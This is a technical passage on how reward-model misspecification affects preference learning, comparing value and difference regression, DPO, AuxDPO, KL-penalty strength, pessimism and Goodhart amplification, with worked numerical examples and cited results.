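Comparison removes any reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt, because it cancels from every reward gap. Errors that differ between responses remain, but some are harmless because they are small for good responses or cannot change which response looks best. None of this lowers the worst-case √d factor, since the needle problem has a single prompt and its errors differ between actions.

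### Errors shared by all responses to a prompt

Suppose a learner can fit only one reward score for detailed responses and one for brief responses, whatever the prompt. There are two equally common prompts. On both, a detailed response is worth 1 and a brief one 0.5, but raters score every response to the second prompt two points too high. In the data, detailed responses make up three quarters of the responses to the first prompt and one quarter of the responses to the second.

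| Prompt | Rating of detailed | Rating of brief | Share of detailed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Second | 3 | 2.5 | 25% |

A least-squares fit to the ratings scores each kind of response at its average, 1.5 for detailed and 2.0 for brief. The learner therefore gives brief responses and loses 0.5 on every prompt, however many ratings it collects. Brief responses average higher only because they appeared more often on the generously rated prompt. If the same people compare responses instead, the detailed one wins 62% of the time on either prompt, and the learner recovers both the order and the gap.

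The worst-case error ε therefore overstates the problem for a preference learner. In this example, ε is 1 when measured against the ratings, but what matters for comparisons is the error left after subtracting the best constant for each prompt, which is 0. This remaining error can also replace ε in the earlier upper bound for log-loss fits, because that bound uses ε only to limit the errors in gaps.

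An error cancels in a comparison only when both responses answer the same prompt and the error adds the same amount to each. If people's judgments are twice as decisive on one prompt as on another, the apparent reward gaps between responses to that prompt double, and comparison does not correct this.

### Regression on values and on differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this cancellation in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. Their data are numerical rewards for several responses to each prompt. Value regression fits these rewards by least squares, while value-difference regression fits the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. They assume that the true reward is a function in the reward class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt.

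Let ε_aprx be the smallest average squared error that any function in the class achieves on the rewards. It is an average in squared units, unlike ε. For a finite class, the bounds on the average squared error, after removing each prompt's mean error, are of order

- values: 2ε_aprx + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · log(size of the class)
- differences: [F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(size of the class).

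N_x is the number of prompts and N is the total number of rated responses. F is the largest value that any function in the class takes, R is the largest reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Only the first bound has a term that more data cannot remove. The second also divides F·R by N instead of N_x, which matters when prompt-level terms make the rewards much larger than the differences the learner has to model.

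Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression fails, since an upper bound with an extra term does not prove that it does. The case resembles the example with detailed and brief responses. One action is better on both prompts by an eighth of the reward range, but it appears mostly on the prompt with low rewards. The function class contains only the correct function and one that matches each action's average reward. The second has an average squared error of 0.11, in units of the squared reward range, and the correct function has 0.28. Value regression therefore picks the wrong function with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows, and loses an eighth of the reward range every time. Difference regression picks the correct function as soon as the data contain one prompt with both actions. With ten prompts and two responses to each, that happens at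 least 99% of the time.

### When differences lose useful information

For linear classes, neither method is always better. Difference regression avoids the bias from prompt-level errors but discards the information in a reward's absolute level, which increases the variance of the estimate if that level is reliable.

One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a single prompt and a single feature, which equals 1 for a common response and 2 for a rare one. If the reward is exactly proportional to the feature, every rating of the common response helps to determine the weight, but the difference between two such ratings doesn't, because it is only noise. If the rare response makes up 1% of 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the weight is about 0.03σ for value regression and 0.32σ for difference regression.

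Lee and colleagues tested this tradeoff in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. The true reward depends on which of two sides of a cube an action lies on. The data favor one side for each prompt, and the experimenters vary the probability of including the other. They also add a prompt-level error, measured relative to the typical size of the true reward. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a positive number means difference regression did better.

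| Chance of sampling the other side | No prompt-level error | Error of 0.5 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.1 | −0.0007 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 0.5 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

In the first row, no prompt has responses from both sides, so differences can't show which side is better. Preference data have the same weakness if nobody ever compares two kinds of response. In the other rows, using values works slightly better when there is no prompt-level error, and using differences works much better when that error is large. A learner can choose between the methods, or mix them, by checking which mixture best predicts differences on prompts it has not trained on. In the simulation, this came close to the better method except in the first row, where the check relies on differences between the two sides, which are missing.

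In the second experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models supplied the ratings. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on 800 prompts and used them to pick responses for the other 200. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The experiment does not establish that prompt-level errors caused the improvement, because the researchers did not control those errors as they did in the simulation.

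### What carries over to Bradley–Terry labels

Both methods in these theorems use squared loss on numerical rewards. Bradley–Terry labels record preferences rather than numerical rewards, but the prompt-level term still cancels exactly. If that term is the only error, the class contains a function that gives the correct preference probabilities, and a log-loss fit with enough well-distributed data will recover the correct reward gaps.

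These rates do not hold for the logistic loss, because saturated comparisons reintroduce the curvature factor κ into the estimation error. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the logistic loss has a similar tradeoff between bias and variance, but they ran one test with it, using a learned score to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 problems after training on preferences and 15 after value regression. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

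A developer with several ratings per prompt can also remove the shared error without asking anyone to compare responses. When each prompt has the same number of ratings, difference regression is equivalent to value regression with a free constant for each prompt, which absorbs the shared error. With only one rating per prompt, the constant would absorb the whole rating and leave nothing to learn from.

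### Are people better at comparing than at scoring?

A rater can also add a similar error to all their scores, since one rater may be generous and another strict. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring and comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each of seven tasks had 100 participants, randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparison version. To measure both on the same scale, Shah and colleagues converted each participant's scores for consecutive questions into comparisons.

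| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
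| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "error" is the rate at which participants disagreed.)

Comparing was more accurate and faster than scoring in every task, although part of the time saved comes from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The accuracy advantage can't come from removing a person's constant tendency to score high or low, because each comparison converted from scores used two scores from the same person, which had already cancelled that tendency. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one. The reward learner that simulates comparisons by looking up two rewards is therefore a poor model of human judgment, though it is still valid for proving lower bounds.

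A comparison still yields only one bit, so lower noise does not guarantee a better estimate. Shah and colleagues prove that, with equally many judgments of the same items, the best achievable error falls with the number of judgments and grows with the number of items at the same rates for scoring and comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the resulting rule that comparison is more accurate if its noise variance, multiplied by a factor that depends on that noise and the range of true values, is below the noise variance of scoring.

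The theorems don't determine where the threshold lies in practice. If judges have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and true values lie between −1 and 1, the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of more than 500 million. For the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between −B and B and noise scale 1, the upper bound on the squared error contains the factor (e^B + e^(−B))⁴, which equals κ². The matching lower bound doesn't contain this factor. Like the other published bounds with κ, these two concern only estimation error.

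### Errors specific to a response

If the rewards for two responses are each wrong by ε in opposite directions, the gap between them is wrong by 2ε. This doubling affects ratings as much as comparisons, because a learner that chooses between two responses always relies on the gap.

Most errors are partly shared. Suppose that a model's errors on two responses to the same prompt average zero, have variance s² and have correlation c. The error in the gap then has variance

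2s²(1 − c).

The variance of the error in the reward gap is less than s², the variance for a single response, only if the correlation c between the two responses' errors is above one half. With a typical error of 0.5 on each response, the typical error in the gap is 0.32 if the correlation is 0.8, and 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated. A reward model that misjudges how hard a prompt is will make highly correlated errors on the two responses, so the errors mostly cancel. If it overrates long responses, the errors cancel only when the two responses have similar lengths.

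Lee and colleagues prove that when errors differ between responses, some loss is unavoidable even with numerical ratings. In their construction, each prompt has two responses, and all the misspecification is in the rarer response, which has probability 1/C in the data. For any learner, there is a true reward under which the expected loss is at least of order √(C·ε_aprx). The worst-case error in this construction is √(2C·ε_aprx), and the guaranteed loss from misspecification is one eighth of that. The factor √C therefore comes from measuring the error as an average, and the result does not show that a worst-case ε is amplified.

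### Errors that shrink as responses improve

A learner can also tolerate large errors on bad responses, provided it still recognizes them as bad. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, study reward functions r whose error is, as in the earlier corruption result, at most a fraction ρ of an action's shortfall from the best:

|r(action) − r*(action)| ≤ ρ · (r*_best − r*(action)), with ρ < 1.

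The error is zero at the best action. At any other action, r can exceed the true reward by at most a fraction ρ of the gap between that action's true reward and the best reward, so r and the true reward have the same best action. For example, if responses a, b and c have true rewards of 5, 4.6 and 0, a ρ of 0.3 allows no error on a, up to 0.12 on b and up to 1.5 on c. The error on c can be almost four times the gap between a and b, and a will still have the highest reward under r.

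The learner still has to find this function from data. Liu, Qiao and colleagues show that LinUCB, which can fail badly under a uniform error of ε, still has regret of order √T if ρ is below roughly 1/(8d√log T). LinUCB maintains a set of plausible weights, and misspecification could make this set exclude the best weights. But, as in the corruption argument, the regret limits the total effect of the errors. When ρ is small enough, a set about twice the usual width is enough to account for this effect, and regret stays low enough to keep the errors small.

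The condition on ρ is strict: with 10 features and a million rounds, ρ must be below about 0.004. An elimination algorithm works for ρ up to 1/(16√d), or about 0.02 for 10 features, and this limit does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues independently developed a similar specialized algorithm, because their general method for corrupted rewards does not reach the optimal rate for this kind of error.

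These algorithms observe rewards. For preferences, the earlier derivation from corruption bounds set an even stricter requirement, that ρ be below about 1/(κd). Liu, Qiao and colleagues also study a weaker condition that suits preferences better. It requires only that the model's shortfalls be within a fraction ρ of the true ones, so the model may shift all rewards up or down by the same amount. This shift cancels in a comparison, whereas LinUCB with observed rewards needs an extra feature to learn it.

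### Where the near-ties are

A log-loss fit gives near-ties much more weight than saturated comparisons, so its errors tend to fall on large gaps. When the near-ties are between good responses, these errors follow the same harmless pattern. Suppose the class contains only two functions, H and K, and half the data compare a with b and half compare b with c.

| Response | True reward | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|
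| a | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| b | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| c | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

H has a larger worst-case error than K (1.5 against 0.3), but choosing H's top-rated option, a, loses nothing, while choosing K's, b, loses 0.4. Least squares on the reward gaps would select K, whose average squared error is 0.15 against 1.13 for H. Log-loss selects H, whose average excess loss is 0.0096 against 0.0155 for K. H's only error is rating c too high, which adds little to the log-loss because the logistic curve is flat at large reward gaps.

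The earlier example with F and G had the opposite result because its near-tie was between d and e, which are both two points worse than a. The logistic weights depend only on the size of the gap, so a tie between two excellent responses gets the same weight as a tie between two useless ones. Learners that choose their own comparisons mostly produce ties between excellent responses, but a fixed dataset sampled from a weak model may contain many ties between useless ones, since two answers to a hard question are often both wrong.

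### When a large error cannot change the choice

Sometimes the features guarantee that the fitted reward ranks the best action first, however large its error. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions, whose rewards are 20 and 18, and a single feature, whose values are 3 and 1. The best linear fit has a worst-case error of 8.5, more than four times the gap between the rewards. Fitting the first action alone gives a weight of 20/3, or about 6.7, and fitting the second alone gives 18. Any least-squares fit to noiseless data from both actions is a weighted average of these two numbers, so the weight is positive and the first action always gets the higher fitted reward.

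The general test likewise finds the weights that exactly fit the rewards of each set of d actions with linearly independent features. If all of these weights rank the truly best action first, so does every least-squares fit, whatever mixture of actions the learner has tried. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that LinUCB then has regret of order √T, provided that the ranking also holds under small changes in the rewards. The same holds for a simple learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t. In a version with contexts, the weights must rank the best action first in every context.

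A short derivation extends the test to preferences. Let z be the difference in features between the two responses of a pair, u their true reward gap, and n the pair's share of the data. With unlimited data, the weights w of the log-loss fit satisfy

Σ n · [σ(w·z) − σ(u)] · z = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Since σ is increasing, each bracket equals some positive slope times (w·z − u). The fit is therefore also a least-squares fit to the true gaps, with positive weights that depend on those slopes. It follows that if every set of d pairs with independent feature differences gives weights that rank the best response first, the log-loss fit does too. Neither saturation nor poor coverage can then reverse the choice, because both only change the weights in the average.

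Comparisons can pass this test when ratings fail it. In the two-action example by Ghosh and colleagues (rewards −0.2 and 0.5, features 1 and 2), the ratings imply weights of −0.2 and 0.25. The negative weight ranks the first action higher, and the positive weight ranks the second higher. A comparison involves only the reward gap of 0.7 and the feature difference of 1, so it implies a weight of 0.7, which correctly ranks the second action higher. Adding a constant feature would give the same protection to a learner that uses ratings.

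Xing's example, in which the Bradley–Terry fit wrongly ranked B above A, correctly fails the test. The log-odds of 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C alone put B first. The needle problem also fails, because comparisons among ordinary actions imply weights of zero.

The condition becomes demanding as features are added. With one feature, the informative pairs must all favor more of that feature or all favor less of it. With 10 features and 100 pairs, there are up to 17 trillion sets of pairs to check, and the check requires the true reward gaps. The condition can explain why a badly misspecified model chose well, but a developer cannot use it to certify a reward model in advance.

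## How does the amplification appear when the preference data are fixed, as in offline RLHF and DPO?

A learner with fixed preference data cannot request the comparison that would expose its error, so the damage from misspecification depends on which pairs the data contain. DPO has the further difficulty that its reward class contains only the rewards its policies can express. The main protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which can keep the loss below ε if it is strong. If the penalty is weak, the policy can concentrate on responses the data barely cover.

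### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

In offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward function r̂ to the comparisons by log-loss. A second stage then trains the policy π to maximize

average of r̂ under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the solution for each prompt is

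π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) · exp(r̂(response)/β).

A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

DPO instead fits the policy directly, choosing the one whose implied rewards, β·log(π/π_ref), have the lowest log-loss.

The two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies imply. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies one such case, the linear softmax class, whose policies multiply π_ref by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The implied rewards are linear in those features, so DPO with this class has the same ε as a linear reward model. In practice, the reward model is often a separate network that can represent rewards the policy cannot imply, and the two routes can then lead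 to different policies.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO chooses the policy in its class that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL( σ(true gap) ‖ σ(implied gap) ),

where n(a, b) is the number of times the dataset compares a with b. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policies can express. Each term is the excess log-loss from the earlier analysis of log-loss fits, so for small errors a pair with true gap u has a weight of about n·σ'(u).

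A language model policy with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional surface of reward functions, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. This surface usually doesn't contain the true reward, so the weights matter.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The implied rewards are w, −w and 0, with w = βθ, so the policy cannot favor both of the first two responses over the third. Each pair on its own would lead to a different w:

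| Only pair in the data | True reward gap | Fitted w | Response DPO favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets w close to 1. The implied rewards are then 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best response last. At β = 1, the trained policy chooses the three responses with probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. Its average reward is 1.85, down from 2 for the starting policy. The labels are already clean and unlimited, so more data cannot help. A stronger penalty makes the drop smaller but does not remove it, and at β = 10 the average is 1.97.

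Training the same one-parameter policy on the true rewards at β = 1 would produce a policy that chooses response 2 about 66% of the time and has an average reward of 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues credit two-stage RLHF with this advantage, provided its reward model has learned the true rewards. A reward model restricted to w, −w and 0 would lead to the same policy as DPO. The example therefore shows the harm caused by a small reward class, which two-stage RLHF avoids only if it uses a larger class.

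Guo claims a more general advantage for two-stage RLHF. When a small fraction γ of the labels is random, DPO has an error of order γ, while RLHF supposedly has an error of order γ², provided that the reward class contains a function within order γ² of the truth. But minimizing the log-loss must also select that function. A flexible reward model trained on the same labels would fit the same distorted gaps as DPO and have an error of order γ.

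### The class, the pair counts and the logistic weights

The restricted class makes the failure possible. If DPO could set each response's reward independently, it would match all the gaps regardless of how often each pair appears in the data. In the restricted class, the smallest worst-case error is ε = 0.75. The function with w = −0.5 achieves this error after a constant shift and still ranks response 2 first, so the class contains a function that makes the right choice.

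The pair counts determine whether DPO finds such a function. If all three pairs are equally common, w is about −0.43 and DPO favors response 2. If comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs split the rest evenly, the policy starts to move in the wrong direction.

The logistic curve contributes little here, moving the threshold only two percentage points from the 67% share above which least squares on the true gaps would fail. Multiplying all the rewards by five lowers the log-loss threshold to about 60% and leaves the least-squares threshold unchanged. The log-loss then gives less weight to the largest gap, between 2 and 3, which is evidence for the right answer. At a share of 64%, DPO would then choose wrongly because of the logistic curve alone.

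Choosing response 1 instead of response 2 causes a loss of 1, or about 1.3ε. Even the best function in a class can cause a loss of up to 2ε, so the ranking is reversed but the error is not greatly amplified. Much larger amplification requires the product of density ratio and curvature described earlier.

Gopalan and colleagues also use the example to argue that good coverage is not sufficient. The starting policy gives every response a probability of 1/3, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the starting policy does. But this bound measures coverage of single responses, and the dataset covers pairs badly because it rarely compares responses 1 and 2. If both responses in each comparison were drawn independently from the starting policy, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would favor the right response. The reversal therefore requires a dataset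 whose pairs were collected differently.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between reward functions. When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting point, and the best parameters are approximately

θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · (average over π_ref of reward × gradient of log π).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy responds to each parameter. The reward enters only through the average in the last factor, so two reward functions with the same average lead to the same policy. In the example, this average is (r₁ − r₂)/3, so the reward of response 3 has no effect. DPO went wrong because it fitted w mainly to comparisons with response 3.

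AuxDPO adds a free correction to the implied reward of each response and fits the corrections together with the policy. The corrections must leave the average unchanged, so they can absorb only the part of the reward that would not affect the RLHF policy. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must receive the same correction. Setting w to −0.5 and the corrections to 2.5, 2.5 and 1 reproduces the true rewards exactly. The pair counts then no longer matter, as long as some comparisons involve response 2. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough β, AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the RLHF policy.

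The version for large models departs from this theorem. A dataset of n comparisons has 2n corrections, far fewer than the number of parameters in a language model. The constraint can then normally hold exactly on the dataset only if every correction is zero, which reduces the method to ordinary DPO. The implementation therefore applies a soft penalty within each batch and keeps the corrections from shrinking to zero.

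Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten answer options each, and RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on either 80% of the benchmark or the separate UltraFeedback dataset, and measured accuracy as how often the model scored the preferred response higher than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

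| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
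| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one of them, with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro. It got 25.4% correct before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO. AuxDPO improved accuracy in all ten subjects that the paper lists, while DPO lowered it in five, including law and history.

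These results don't show that misspecification caused the difference, because nobody knows the true reward behind UltraFeedback, and AuxDPO's thousands of extra variables could help in other ways. Gopalan and colleagues give more direct evidence from training fewer parameters. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was significant when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where the policy class is most restricted.

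### How much data a weak penalty requires

Poor coverage increases the amount of data needed even when the reward class is correct. If rewards span a range of B, the penalized policy can make a response at most e^(B/β) times as likely as the starting policy does. Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove that fitting a reward with plain log loss and then optimizing it with the penalty finds a near-optimal policy from fixed data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons in their theorem contains the factor (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1). The factor is about 1,800 at β = 0.5 and 79 billion at β = 0.1.

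The number of rounds DPO needs sometimes grows exponentially in 1/β. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with two responses in which the starting policy almost never produces the better one. DPO then fails with constant probability for at least ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, even if it collects new comparisons from its current policy. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

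*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and one by Foster and colleagues as evidence that any learner needs exponentially many samples, but both results are narrower. Xie and colleagues avoid the exponential growth with an algorithm that deliberately explores, and Foster and colleagues' bound applies to the number of responses the learner must generate, not the number of labels it must collect.

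Kim and colleagues' own lower bound does apply to every method that learns from a fixed dataset of n comparisons, with both responses drawn from the starting policy. In the worst case, the expected divergence of the learned policy from the best one is at least of order

min(C/n, 1/d²),

where d is the number of responses. C is a coverage coefficient that compares how much the features vary under the best policy and under the data. It can reach about e^R if the parameters of the two policies may differ by up to R. In the construction, the starting policy almost always gives the same response, while the best policy is close to uniform. With d = 10 and R = 10, only about 8 comparisons in 10,000 involve two different responses, and the rest contain no information. A learner that can collect fresh comparisons from each updated policy does much better. To reach a parameter error of e, it needs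 on the order of C·log(1/e) comparisons, whereas a learner with fixed data needs C/e².

The exponential factor in these results comes from the weak penalty, not from the flat part of the logistic curve. For a reward gap of 1, the curvature factor κ is only 5.1, but at β = 0.1 the density ratio can reach 22,000.

Kim and colleagues assume that the best policy lies in the learner's class, so their bound concerns estimation error and goes to zero as n grows. They note that a wrong class would add an error term, but they do not calculate it. A short derivation gives an upper bound for the two-stage route. When the policy can take any form, the loss in the penalized objective from using r̂ instead of the true reward r* equals 1/(2β) times the variance of r̂ − r*, under the policy for some reward function between the two. Suppose that the pairs come independently from π_ref and that all rewards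 span at most B. The density-ratio limit and the earlier bound of κε² on the log-loss fit's average squared gap error then give, with unlimited data,

penalized loss ≤ κ · ε² · e^(B/β) / (4β).

With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.047 at β = 0.5, slightly less than ε. At β = 0.25 it is 0.69, and at β = 0.1 it is far larger than any possible loss. A strong penalty therefore limits the amplification, but it also prevents the policy from gaining much reward.

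### Pessimism needs a known ε

Another protection is pessimism, which penalizes responses whose rewards are uncertain. Suppose one response has won both of its two comparisons with a reference, and another has won 800 out of 1,000. The first has the higher estimated reward, but a pessimistic learner chooses the second because its lower confidence bound is higher. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism makes the learner's loss depend only on how much it underestimates the best policy. The data therefore need to cover the best policy well, but not every policy that might look good by chance.

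When learning from preferences, the learner keeps a set of plausible reward functions, as GINOP does, but evaluates each policy with the function least favorable to it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this approach for rewards that are linear in the features of a fixed encoder. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which sets ε to zero, because the set of plausible functions must contain the true reward.

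If the class is wrong, a set that allows only for noise can eventually exclude even the best function, as it can for a learner that chooses its comparisons. The pessimistic learner then becomes confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example, F correctly ranked a above b and G ranked b above a, but G's log-loss was lower by about 0.00012 per comparison. After a million comparisons, the total difference is about 120, which exceeds the typical allowance of about 4 for two functions, so the set contains only G and the pessimistic learner picks b.

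A learner that knows that ε is 0.1 can widen the set as before, raising the allowance by ε²/2 per comparison, or 5,000 in total. Both functions then remain in the set. The lowest plausible reward, measured relative to c, is 5 for a and 4.7 for b, so the learner correctly picks a. In general, a short derivation shows that with unlimited data this wider set limits the loss to

ε · (2 + √(2C*κ)),

where C* is the density ratio between comparisons of the best policy with the reference and the comparisons in the data. Pessimism thus removes the dependence on how well the data cover the learner's own final policy, but the factor √κ remains.

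The learner needs a roughly correct value of ε. If ε is too low, the set can still exclude the best function, and if it is too high, the learner treats even well-supported differences as uncertain and stays with whatever the data cover best. Fixed data may not be enough to determine the right value, because ε is a worst-case error and the worst errors may be on responses that the data barely contain.

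### A spurious reward component and the strength of the penalty

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies the second stage of RLHF on its own, with a reward model that is already wrong. The learned reward is a mixture, r = m·q + (1 − m)·s, where q is the probability that a response is truly acceptable and s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward. The penalized policy is then proportional to

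π_ref · exp(m·q/β) · exp((1 − m)·s/β).

Gans proves that the spurious feature multiplies the total weight of responses with the same true quality by their average of exp((1 − m)·s/β) under the starting policy. As β falls, the largest values of s dominate this average, so even a rare response can have a large effect if its s is large. A spurious component that depended only on the prompt would cancel, as it does in Lee and colleagues' value-difference regression.

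In Gans's example, which the paper calls a two-point example, there are three possible completions and m is 0.6.

| Completion | Starting probability | True acceptability q | Spurious score s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward looks good under the starting policy, where its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. But it is highest for the third completion, which is the worst. Gans proves that average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as β goes to zero. Calculating it for intermediate values shows that the decline comes late:

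| Penalty strength β | Share of completion 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |

At first, weakening the penalty mostly shifts probability from the second completion to the first, which is a real improvement. The third completion's reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so it takes over only when β is about that small. When β is below about 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the starting one. A developer who tested the policy at β = 0.03 would see clear progress and no sign of the decline at smaller β.

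Gans recommends a larger β when a developer cannot trust the reward model. Gans calls the effect Goodhart amplification, after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The amplification comes from optimization concentrating on the error, which does not grow. After the best constant shift, the learned reward is within ε = 0.26 of true acceptability. Choosing the third completion instead of the first lowers true acceptability by 0.5, just under 2ε.

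The example takes the learned reward as given, so the link function does not affect it. Fitting that reward to comparisons could make the error larger. If both completions in each pair came from the starting policy, only about 4% of the comparisons would pair the third completion with a different one, so an error in its fitted reward could add little to the average log loss. Training with a weak penalty could then raise that completion's probability from 2% to nearly 100%, a density ratio of almost 50.
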